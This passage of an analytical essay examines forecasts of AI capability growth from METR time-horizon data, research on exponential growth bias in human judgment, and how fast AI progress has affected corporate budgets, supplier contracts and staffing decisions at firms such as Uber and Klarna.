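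METR's time horizons don't show that the pace has doubled either, since November's doubling time was longer than January's estimate of 89 days for models released since 2024. METR's result and the one for Anthropic's internal models could both be right, because METR's covers public models from all developers. But buyers can use only the public models, which show no clear sign yet of growth faster than the 3.6-month rate.

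Anthropic and METR agree that progress is speeding up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it might soon reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly a doubling of the pace. She thinks Anthropic has already reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early-warning threshold by July.

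Cotra then estimates how much AI must be helping researchers for progress to go twice as fast. Better models come from better methods and more computing. If computing grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of researchers' work, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times.

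That is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but the match is limited evidence because both figures are uncertain. Staff reports may be unreliable, since developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Cotra's result depends heavily on her assumption that researchers' work and computing are equally important. If researchers' work counted for a third and computing for two thirds, the required increase would be eight to 27 times, before allowing for easy ideas running out.

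Better models do more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on which effect is stronger. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict years of progress compressed into months. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, but their separate methods, starting from much the same evidence, give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz reports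 that Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up during the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. If METR's central estimate is right, specialists who follow AI full time failed to foresee a major change in its pace one quarter ahead.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may have given AI capability a boost that can't continue at the same rate. Companies at first used little computing for it, so they could increase the amount quickly by taking computing from other kinds of training. Suppose a company's total computing grows fourfold a year and the amount it uses for reinforcement learning grows tenfold. Reinforcement learning's share of the total then multiplies by 2.5 each year. If the share starts at 10%, it reaches 25% after one year, 63% after two, and 100% midway through the third. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only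 as fast as the total. If the share starts at 1%, the extra growth lasts about five years. Companies don't publish the share, so outsiders can't tell how close the limit is.

Past predictions about reinforcement learning have been wrong in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that it would raise METR's horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of less than four hours. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no large jump. Early in 2026, others predicted that the boost would fade and the doubling time would return to seven months during 2026 or 2027. November's result shows no sign of this yet.

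Growth in computing could also slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected this in their February forecasts, along with slower growth in the number of researchers. But the effect on capability might be delayed. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that no company's training run had been substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Time horizons still grew severalfold in the year after that release, so rapid progress doesn't always require a larger training run.

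Past data make it hard to tell how much a slowdown in the growth of computing would matter. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) examined a similar problem in manufacturing, where costs may fall because time passes or because firms gain experience by producing more. When production grows steadily, so does experience, and both explanations lead to similar forecasts. Likewise, if computing had grown at a steady rate, AI forecasts based on time and on computing would agree until that rate changed.

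The money for computing increasingly comes from customers. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. The growth rate rose partly because Anthropic, which has grown about tenfold a year compared with OpenAI's three- to fourfold, became a larger share of the total.

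Revenue growth like this supports fast progress for now, but it can't last long. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of roughly $30 billion in early 2026. If that grew eightfold a year, it would reach $240 billion after one year, $1.9 trillion after two and $15 trillion after three, about half the current output of the US economy. Investors can pay for computing before the revenue arrives, but only while they expect it to come. Electricity supply also limits growth, because power stations and grid connections take years to build.

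These limits would probably affect a two-year projection more than a six-month one, because companies will train most of the models due in the next few months on chips they already have. A deliberate pause could slow progress much sooner, and forecasters can't predict one from the trend.

### Six months, a year, two years

The effect of a change in pace grows over time. The table starts from 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. In the first row, the pace falls smoothly, halving each year, and in the last row it doubles each year.

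| Pace of progress | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each year | 72 hours | 143 hours | 329 hours |
| Stays the same | 86 hours | 272 hours | 2,740 hours |
| Doubles each year | 107 hours | 757 hours | about 600,000 hours |

After six months, the highest projection is 1.5 times the lowest. ErnestScribbler found that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3, so projecting six months ahead adds less uncertainty than the starting figure already contains. Even projections based on doubling times of 3.6 and seven months differ only by a factor of 1.8 after six months.

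The table's figures for one year ahead span a factor of five, but a projection is still useful if it is given as a range. For public models on well-specified software tasks, a range of roughly 90 to 750 hours by November 2027 covers both the seven-month doubling time and a doubling of the pace. That range excludes a standstill, but it is too wide to show whether agents will manage two-week projects or four-month ones.

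Two years ahead, the projections range from about two months of full-time work to 300 years. The top figure isn't a serious prediction, because hours of human work would probably stop being a sensible measure long before then. Cotra argues that most projects lasting many months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each, so a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on much larger projects if other agents divided up the work. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing a project well requires understanding all of it. At METR's latest rate, the horizon would pass 80 hours in under six months and a working month of 160 hours in about nine months.

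Forecasters disagree most about this longer period. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the timing dramatically.

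METR's trend can therefore reasonably be used to make a single estimate up to about six months ahead, and to give a wide range up to about 12 months ahead. Beyond 18 months, it supports little more than expecting agents to handle considerably longer software tasks than they do now. Even at the slowest growth rate in the table, the time horizon grows 12-fold in two years.

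## Why do people misjudge compounding growth?

Most people who commit money or staff to AI rely on an impression of how much better the tools will get, rather than calculating a range of projections. When growth compounds, such impressions tend to be too low. Psychologists call this tendency to underestimate compounding growth *exponential growth bias*, and have studied it since the 1970s, mainly with savings, debts and epidemics.

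### Early experiments

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on how people judge compounding growth. They showed people the start of a growing series, such as pollution figures, and asked them to continue it by intuition. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the last, so the number five steps after 148 is about 22,000. People's answers usually fall far short. Teichman and Zamir (2022) describe an experiment in which 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

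Wagenaar and Sagaria proposed that people underestimate exponential growth because they shrink the exponent. In their model, when a quantity grows as a × c^t, people estimate it as k × a × c^(bt), with b below 1. If b is one half and k is 1, people see tenfold growth as roughly threefold.

Stango and Zinman introduced the bias to economics in 2009, using US household finance surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people to work out a loan's interest rate from its repayments. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year. The $200 of interest is 20% of the loan, but the annual rate is about 35% because the borrower has the full $1,000 only for the first month. In the surveys, 98% of people underestimated the rate. Those with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to income, saved less, held less of their wealth in shares and had a lower net worth.

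The survey question is a rough measure of the bias. Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* points out that respondents earned nothing for a correct answer, and that their answers also depend on what interest rates they think are normal.

### Measuring the bias

Levy and Tasoff describe each person's reasoning with one number, α, which is 0 for someone who ignores compounding and 1 for someone who gets it right. In between, people reason as if only a share α of the interest earned further interest and the rest went under a mattress. For a quantity that grows at a rate i for T periods, the person expects it to multiply by

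(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α) × i × T

When α is 1, the second term disappears and the first gives the correct answer. When α is 0, the formula becomes 1 + iT, a straight line.

METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months equals growth of 21.2% a month. After a year, the correct multiple is 1.212^12, or about 10. Someone who ignores compounding entirely would expect 1 + 12 × 0.212, or about 3.5. The median person in Levy and Tasoff's experiment had an α of 0.53 and would expect 1.112^12 + 0.47 × 0.212 × 12, or about 4.8.

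| Expected multiple at 21.2% a month | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (α = 1) | 3.2 | 10 | 101 | 1,014 |
| Median participant (α = 0.53) | 2.5 | 4.8 | 15 | 50 |
| Fully linear (α = 0) | 2.3 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 8.6 |

The bias hardly matters for a six-month plan, but over a three-year contract the median participant would expect a twentieth of the true growth.

To estimate α, Levy and Tasoff invited a random sample from a panel of US households, and 569 people took part online. They had a week to answer and could use any tools. One question asked for the value of $100 after 20 periods of growth at 10%. The correct answer is $673, and someone who reasons linearly would say $300. Participants earned 80 cents for each answer within 10% of the correct value, and less or nothing for less accurate answers.

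A third of the participants had an α of zero, and only 4% were completely correct. Neither age nor education was related to the bias. After allowing for income, education and other differences, people who reasoned correctly had 55% to 90% more savings than people who reasoned linearly. The bias may not have caused this gap, since people who take more care with money may both save more and answer more carefully.

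The formula also predicts that the error depends on the period over which the growth rate is stated. Three-quarters of the participants got growth over a single period exactly right, because nothing had compounded yet. A linear reasoner who is told that a quantity grows 21.2% a month expects it to grow sixfold in two years. The same person expects 19-fold growth if told that it grows tenfold a year. The correct answer is about 100-fold in both cases, so the yearly figure misleads less. Lenders have an incentive to quote rates over short periods, because borrowers then underestimate the interest more. A British payday lender advertised its loans at 1% a day, which compounds to 3,778% a year, but a linear reasoner would take it for 365%.

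### Confidence in wrong answers

People who know they are bad at calculating compound growth could ask for help. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) tested whether they would, with 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California. The students answered 32 questions about growth, and a perfect answer to one randomly chosen question earned $25. Before answering for money, they stated how much they would pay to see the correct answer.

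Students who answered without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67 to them, but they offered $5.70 for it. Overall, 86% of students overestimated how well they would do, and the most biased students tended to be the most overconfident.

The students also offered about $4.50 for the use of a spreadsheet. Those who got one earned only 14 cents more than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On nearly half the questions, students valued the spreadsheet as highly as the answer itself. A spreadsheet presumably helps only someone who knows which formula to enter.

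Overconfidence may cost people money outside the laboratory too. In *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*, Goda, Levy and colleagues found that people unaware of their own biases had less saved for retirement than people who were equally biased but knew it.

### The COVID-19 pandemic

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) studied this bias in March 2020, using a number that nearly everyone was following. They asked Americans to guess the total number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so people underestimated the growth, by 45.7% on average.

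The error was larger among conservatives than among liberals. Lammers and colleagues link this to President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus, which suggests that political loyalty, as well as poor arithmetic, can affect such estimates.

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, to imagine a country with 974 infections, growing by 26% a day, and estimate the number after 30 days. The median answer was 15,000, while the correct answer is about a million. Assuming linear growth, with the first day's increase repeated every day, would give about 8,600.

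The students also estimated the benefit of measures that cut growth from 26% to 9% a day. The measures would prevent about 986,000 infections, but the median answer was 8,600. *Intuition and exponential growth*, which reports the same results, notes that the bias was most common on this question. Here 94% of students guessed too low, compared with 90% on fast growth and 65% on slow growth. People who argue about whether AI's doubling time is seven months or 3.6 months are also comparing growth rates, and they will probably underestimate how much the difference matters.

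### Which remedies work?

Schonger and Sele randomly gave the students different wordings of the same problem. Some read that cases grow by 26% a day and others that they double every three days. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days and others estimated how long cases would take to reach a million.

| Wording | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|
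| 26% a day, number of cases | 15,000 | 999,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days, number of cases | 256,000 | 997,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day, time to a million | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days, time to a million | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

Giving people doubling times helped, and asking them when cases would reach a given number helped more, probably because misjudging the growth rate distorts a date less than a case count. Someone who thinks the doubling time is six days instead of three will expect a million cases after 60 days instead of 30, an error of a factor of two. Their estimate of the cases after 30 days will be too low by a factor of 32. The median answer can be correct even when most individuals are wrong, though, since errors in both directions can cancel out.

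Asking "When will an agent be able to do this 40-hour job?" should produce better answers than asking "How much better will agents be in a year?", although none of these studies tested questions about AI.

Breaking the estimate into steps also helps. Lammers and colleagues told two groups that US cases were doubling every three days and asked how many there would be after 15 days. One group answered directly, while the other first made an estimate for every third day. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and its members were more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown.

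A warning is less certain to help. In another of their studies, a three-sentence warning about the bias made people's estimates more accurate, but it also told them that cases doubled every three days, which the comparison group wasn't told. Knowing the doubling time may explain much of the improvement. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, students who knew about the bias still fell for it, and earlier attempts to teach people about it had mixed results.

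The evidence on charts is also mixed. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues found that people estimated much more accurately from logarithmic charts than from ordinary ones. Levy and Tasoff showed some online participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rates, but it had no effect. Their participants could already use calculators and ask for advice, so those willing to use help may have had it before they saw the graph.

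The safest remedy may be to have someone else do the calculation and state the answer. Stango and Zinman later found that lenders charged the most biased borrowers higher rates than others. The gap was narrower where authorities enforced a rule requiring lenders to state the annual rate.

Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, suggests two rules of thumb for estimating compounding growth. Dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, and ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000. At 21.2% a month, the first rule gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, close to the true 3.6. He also advises people to write down their predictions and compare them with what happens, because they tend to forget how wrong they were.

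### What people expect of AI

Nathan Meikle, a business professor at the University of Kansas, has applied this research to AI. His 2024 article with Bryan Bonner, *Unaware and Unaccepting*, reports two experiments with several hundred Americans, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. The experiments found that people underestimate AI and resist unwelcome conclusions even when these follow from growth rates they chose themselves. Meikle's earlier dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), describes six studies in detail. The participants were Americans who do small online tasks for pay, and they received between 10 and 30 cents.

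In September 2017, 213 participants estimated when computers would be able to do 12 tasks, or had first done them. Computers had already done four of the tasks, including beating a professional at poker and identifying types of cancer. The median answers for these four ranged from 2020 to 2030, and between 5% and 15% of participants thought computers would never do them. The median answer for writing computer programs as well as people do was 2030, and 15% said computers would never do it.

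Meikle attributes these answers to exponential growth bias, but they may only show that people hadn't heard the news. Someone who doesn't know that a computer has won at poker hasn't necessarily extrapolated anything.

In another study, Meikle found that the public predicted advanced AI sooner than experts did, the opposite of what he had expected. He asked 388 people when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and when a computer would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge must be unable to tell its written answers from a person's. The public gave even odds of machines matching people at most jobs by 2040, five years before the date in earlier surveys of AI experts, and of a computer passing the test by 2030, ten years before the experts' date. The comparison is rough because the experts were surveyed four to eight years before the public, but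 it doesn't support the idea that the public always expects too little of AI.

The largest errors came from a question about money. Meikle told 455 people that a bank would pay a fixed rate on a $1 deposit and asked them to guess the balance in later years without calculating. When the rate was 10% a year, 61% of them guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. When it was 50% a year, everyone guessed too low for year 40. The correct balance was $11 million, and the median error he reports implies a median guess of about $135.

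#### Unwelcome conclusions

Meikle also studied *motivated reasoning*, people's tendency to reach conclusions they would like to be true. He divided 802 people into two groups. He asked one group how many times more intelligent humans are than computers, or computers than humans, and how much more intelligent computers become each year. He then showed them what their answers implied for 50 years' time. For example, if someone said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year, their answers implied that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. The other group answered the same questions with chimpanzees in place of humans.

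On a seven-point scale, agreement with the implied result that computers would overtake humans averaged 4.29, compared with 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among people who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. People were therefore a little less willing to accept the result for humans, but even those averages were slightly above the middle of the scale.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence of wishful thinking. Participants chose their own starting levels, so the two groups may have judged very different numbers. They had also estimated how fast computers improve now, and someone can believe in 50% growth this year and, without contradiction, doubt that it will last for 50 years.

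Meikle's next study gave each group the same predictions and changed only the consequences. One prediction was that by 2060 computers and robots would be able to do most of the tasks that humans do today. Some of the 639 participants read only that, some also read that people would then be free to pursue their passions, and some also read that it would cause mass unemployment. Average agreement across four such predictions was 4.16 for the plain version, 4.15 for the pleasant one and 3.66 for the unpleasant one. Adding any consequence makes a statement less likely to be true, but the pleasant consequence did not reduce agreement, so a plausible explanation for the lower agreement with the unpleasant version is that participants disliked the outcome.

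In the last study, 909 people judged claims that computers would either help with essentially all jobs or replace humans in them. They again found the pleasant claim, that computers would help, easier to accept (4.09 versus 3.48). Meikle had expected faster growth to widen this gap but found no clear sign that it did.

#### From individuals to management teams

None of these experiments tested managers deciding in a group. Most participants answered alone, for little or no money, about invented quantities, and Meikle's savers were told not to calculate. A management team has weeks to decide and analysts to help, and one member who does the calculation can correct the others.

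A team will not necessarily do better than an individual, because averaging opinions removes random errors but not a bias that most members share. Ten people with an α of 0.53 would all estimate 4.8-fold growth when the true figure is tenfold. A third of Levy and Tasoff's online participants reasoned linearly even though they could use any tool or ask anyone. Managers may also resist a forecast that threatens their own department, but testing that would require experiments with real teams and real budgets.

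Meikle advises managers to start preparing for AI sooner than their intuition suggests. The experiments only partly support that advice, because participants were given the growth rate or allowed to choose it. Managers have to estimate the rate, and how long it will last, from uncertain evidence.

### Extending a trend too far

Someone can calculate compound growth correctly and still make a bad forecast if the growth rate changes. The US had about 200,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had doubled every three days, they would have reached 6.4 million by the middle of April and the entire population by early May. Someone who assumed linear growth, adding 200,000 cases every three days, would have predicted 1.2 million by mid-April. The actual count was well under a million, so the linear forecast would have been closer. Growth slowed partly because people stayed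 at home, which they did partly because they had seen the projections.

In Meikle's dissertation, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, told him that self-driving cars would probably not drive 90% of the miles in the US until 2025 or 2030, and called himself more pessimistic than most experts. In Meikle's pilot survey of 100 members of the public, the median answer was 2055. Meikle took the gap as a sign that the public would be surprised. But self-driving cars still drive only a small share of US miles in late 2026, and the experts who expected them sooner than Russell did were wrong.

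Julian Schrittwieser warned of the opposite mistake in his September 2025 essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He is a researcher at Anthropic who previously worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. Schrittwieser compared talk of an AI bubble with the first weeks of the pandemic, when politicians and journalists missed what the trend made obvious. He argued that people see AI still making mistakes and wrongly conclude that it will not soon do the work well.

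Schrittwieser relied on METR's time horizons and GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares AI's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. He predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

By METR's measure, he was right with months to spare, since Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February. But an employer would expect a worker who can be left alone all day to succeed more than half the time. In October, OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Reaching eight hours from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025 also took little more than one doubling, so the prediction's success is weak evidence for extrapolations over several years.

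Critics of METR's chart question the evidence behind such predictions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. METR had published each task's topic, so a developer could train for the tasks, even by accident. David Rein of METR defended the trend in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), calling it "extremely robust" and saying that an exponential fits it very well.

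Later results support Rein's view that the trend was real, because measured time horizons kept rising after METR added many tasks. The results don't show how much of the rise comes from training on similar tasks.

The comparison with the pandemic has limits. Infections multiply because each infected person infects others, and cases can't exceed the population. AI progress has no equally simple mechanism and no known ceiling. The early pandemic is a good reason not to dismiss a fast trend just because its current level is low, but it can't show how long the trend in AI will last.

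Schrittwieser also predicted that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027. The wording is so loose that both he and his critics may be able to claim they were right. A firm that wants to plan around the prediction would have to name the tasks and define "frequently" before that date.

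## What do capability jumps do to budgets, contracts and hiring?

Even managers who judge AI's growth correctly have to commit money and staff for longer than any one model stays at the frontier. The leading models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 came out one to four months apart. Many commitments still in force in December 2026 were made when the best models could do far less than the 27-hour tasks METR measured in November.

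| Commitment | Date of decision | Best public model's time horizon then |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year software contract ending in December 2026 | December 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| US federal budget for the year from October 2026 | first drafts in spring 2025 | 1 to 2 hours |
| Company budget for 2026 | November or December 2025 | about 5 hours |

US agencies start drafting the federal budget about 18 months before the financial year begins. Laws and degrees take longer still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. A student who began a four-year computing degree in autumn 2022 enrolled before ChatGPT existed.

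Michael Yaziji, a professor at the business school IMD, writes in *When AI evolves quarterly, but your organization plans annually* (2026) that AI changes in cycles of three to nine months while organisations plan in cycles of three to five years. He calls this mismatch permanent. He offers no data for either figure, and the article's summary gives six to 12 months for AI. Most companies also revise their budgets every year, so the mismatch is usually smaller than he suggests. It matters most where spending depends directly on how much people use AI.

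### Why bills rise while prices fall

Companies increasingly pay for AI by the token, so their bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens they use. If the price falls 13-fold in a year while use grows 20-fold, the bill rises by 54% (20/13 ≈ 1.54).

The consultancy Bain found that the price of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use rose to 4.5 times its earlier level, which makes the bill 2.25 times as high. Fortune (2026) reported the rise in use as 450%, which would literally mean 5.5 times as many tokens and a bill 2.75 times as high. Bain's analysts said the price fell only by half because companies felt compelled to upgrade to newer models instead of saving money by keeping the old ones.

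Use can grow 20-fold without any dramatic change in how people work. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, breaks Uber's spending on AI agents into six factors:

spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

If each of the first five factors rises by 82%, the number of tokens grows 20-fold, although none of the five has even doubled.

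Better agents also use more tokens because they can work for longer. An agent re-sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 on the first turn, 2,000 on the second, and a total of 55,000 over ten turns. Over 20 turns the total is 210,000, almost four times as many for a session twice as long. Suppliers give a large discount on text the model has recently processed, but the cost still grows faster than the length of the session.

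InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, dates the jump in costs to the release of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose better developer tools led people to use them more. All three came out in November 2025, when many companies were settling their 2026 budgets.

Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reports that the median user's AI coding cost at a typical company rose from about $5 a month to $81 in ten months. Jue Wang, a Bain consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that token costs at the big businesses her firm advises had been doubling almost every other month. At that rate, a company that budgeted 12 times its January bill for the year would run out of money in early June. If it had budgeted for the monthly bill to double by December, the money would last only until early July.

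### How common are overruns?

Press reports of AI cost overruns are mostly based on a few surveys by companies that sell help with overruns. SpendHound's *The AI Spend Report* (2026) and McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence* use their publishers' own surveys. Technical Review Middle East's *Rising AI costs push enterprises towards multi-model strategies* covers a Capgemini survey, and CFO Dive covers one by Mavvrik.

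| Survey by | Finding | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| SpendHound | 46% of 172 finance and procurement leaders exceeded their AI budget in 2025 | Tools for managing software spending |
| McKinsey | 93% of respondents exceeded their AI budgets | Consulting, including on AI costs |
| Capgemini | 59% of 500 executives said AI cost more than expected | Consulting and IT services |
| Mavvrik | 11% of 396 organisations can forecast AI costs to within 10%, down from 15% in 2025 | AI cost management |

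The range from 46% to 93% is too wide to support any single figure. Unlike the others, SpendHound also reports on traditional software, for which 37% of its respondents exceeded their budget. With 172 respondents, each of its percentages has a margin of error of about seven points, so AI budgets in 2025 may have been only slightly harder to keep to than ordinary ones.

In Capgemini's survey, organisations that overspent did so by 24% on average. According to BCG, companies planned to double their AI spending in 2026. A company that doubled its budget and then overspent by 24% would have spent about 2.5 times as much as the year before, but it would have budgeted for most of that increase.

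Accounts of Mavvrik's survey differ on how many companies cancelled a programme because of surprise costs. The headline of Mavvrik's *AI Bill Shock Hits the Boardroom* (2026) puts it at one in four, but the text says that 25% "delayed or cancelled" an initiative. CFO Dive interprets the 25% as a share of the 62% of organisations where an unexpected cost had changed a decision, which would be about 16% of all those surveyed.

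Surveys also differ on the consequences. Technology Magazine's *While AI scales, capabilities are tested* (2026) reports a KPMG finding that nearly half of business leaders had scaled back AI agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that only about 20% of organisations had limited their use of AI because of operating costs, and that 60% expected to invest more over the next year. Overruns are probably common, but most companies seem able to afford them.

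### When plans fell behind the technology

Uber is the best-documented case. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already", according to Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges*. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, says the money was for AI coding tools. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, calls it the "IT budget" and says it was gone in the first quarter, but an IT budget would be far larger. If a year's money lasted four months, spending averaged three times the planned rate.

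Uber clearly did not expect its staff to use agents so much. The share of code changes written by its own coding agent rose from less than 1% to about 8% in a few months. Medisetty reports that weekly agent requests then grew 9.4-fold between February and August, doubling roughly every eight weeks.

Better models made that growth possible, but Uber also encouraged it with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by how much AI they used. Total spending stayed roughly flat from April, once its engineers began working to reduce costs. They sent simpler work to cheaper models, limited how much text an agent carries from turn to turn, and showed staff the running cost of each session. For the same model, the cost per request fell by 34% from its peak. That would offset only a 1.5-fold rise in requests, so using cheaper models must also have helped. Uber could have introduced most of these controls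 before the money ran out, so although the pace of AI explains why its forecast was wrong, much of the overspending came from weak cost control.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* headlined its account of the recovery "AI costs down 50%". The cost per session had fallen by about half, but Uber's total bill had not.

Some budget overruns have little to do with forecasting. InternetUA mentions an unnamed company that received a $500 million bill for Claude because managers forgot to set limits for employees. A spending cap would have prevented the overrun, however capable the models were.

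IMD describes another anonymous company, whose procurement team spent three months getting approval for an AI tool that analyses contracts. The team had assumed the tool would stay current during the review, but two newer versions had replaced it by the time the company put it into use. This is the clearest example of technology overtaking a plan, but also the weakest evidence, because nobody can check it and Yaziji doesn't say whether the older version still did the job well enough to be worth having.

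### When firms acted too early

The opposite mistake is to cut staff because of what AI is expected to do. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were rising. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been wrong. The bank could have checked its own call records to see whether it still needed the staff, without having to forecast AI progress.

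The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was hiring people for customer service again. The AI's limits played a part in this reversal. The assistant could handle many chats, but Klarna had assumed that this made it an adequate replacement for people.

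Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, changed its message faster. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said the company would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Within a month, after heavy public criticism, he said he did not see AI replacing what his employees do. The criticism is a better explanation for the change than disappointment with the technology, which can hardly have set in so quickly.

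Surveys suggest that firms often expect too much from AI too soon. The Return on AI Institute's *Study* of more than 1,000 executives concludes that firms have cut jobs because of gains they expect, not gains they have already made. The institute is the research partner of Scaled Agile, which sells management training.

Tinkoff and colleagues report that in mid-2025, 32% of respondents whose organisations used AI expected it to reduce their total workforce over the next year. A year later, only 14% reported such a reduction, and two-thirds reported little or no change. The result was the same among the 552 people who answered in both years, so a change in who responded doesn't explain the gap. In 2026, the share expecting cuts over the following year rose to 39%.

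These predictions were too high in a year when AI capability grew faster than its long-run trend. People can therefore underestimate how fast models improve and still overestimate how soon this will change the number of jobs. A manager who corrected only the first error would have overestimated the change in staffing by even more.

### Depending on one supplier

Depending on one supplier is also risky in a fast-moving market, because it can change its prices or lose its lead. An employee of the travel company Priceline told TechCrunch, in *The token bill comes due* (2026), that a routine renewal of its contract for Cursor, a coding tool, came back at four to five times the price. Many companies had signed flat-rate subscriptions in early 2025, before agents used so many tokens. Anthropic has since moved from a flat fee to charging for use, according to Angelo.

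When a customer's use grows, the supplier bears the added cost under a flat fee until the contract ends, while the customer bears it immediately under a metered contract. A long flat-rate contract therefore protects a company's budget but ties the company to a product that may fall behind. A short metered contract is easier to leave but sets no limit on the bill. McKinsey favours flexible contracts with several suppliers because today's best model may not be the best in six months, though this advice helps more with the risk of falling behind than with rising bills.

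Changing supplier also takes work. Medisetty writes that the best choice of model for Uber shifts every few weeks. To keep up, Uber built tests from its own past work, such as code changes with known bugs, and ran competing models on them. A smaller company may not have the staff to do this. In Capgemini's survey, more than three in five executives expected to use several models within a year, but only a fifth of organisations had fundamentally reviewed their tools, processes or choice of models.

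A company may drop a supplier for reasons other than the quality of its product. In May 2026, Microsoft reportedly began cancelling most of its engineers' licences for Anthropic's Claude Code and moving them to GitHub Copilot CLI. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it had a commercial reason to switch even if Claude Code had kept its lead.

AI also affects contracts for other software. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. A company locked into a three-year licence can't take advantage of this until the licence ends. But a company that builds its own software has to maintain it, and if it relies on one coding agent for that, it depends on that agent instead of on the software vendor.

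### Are companies making money from AI?

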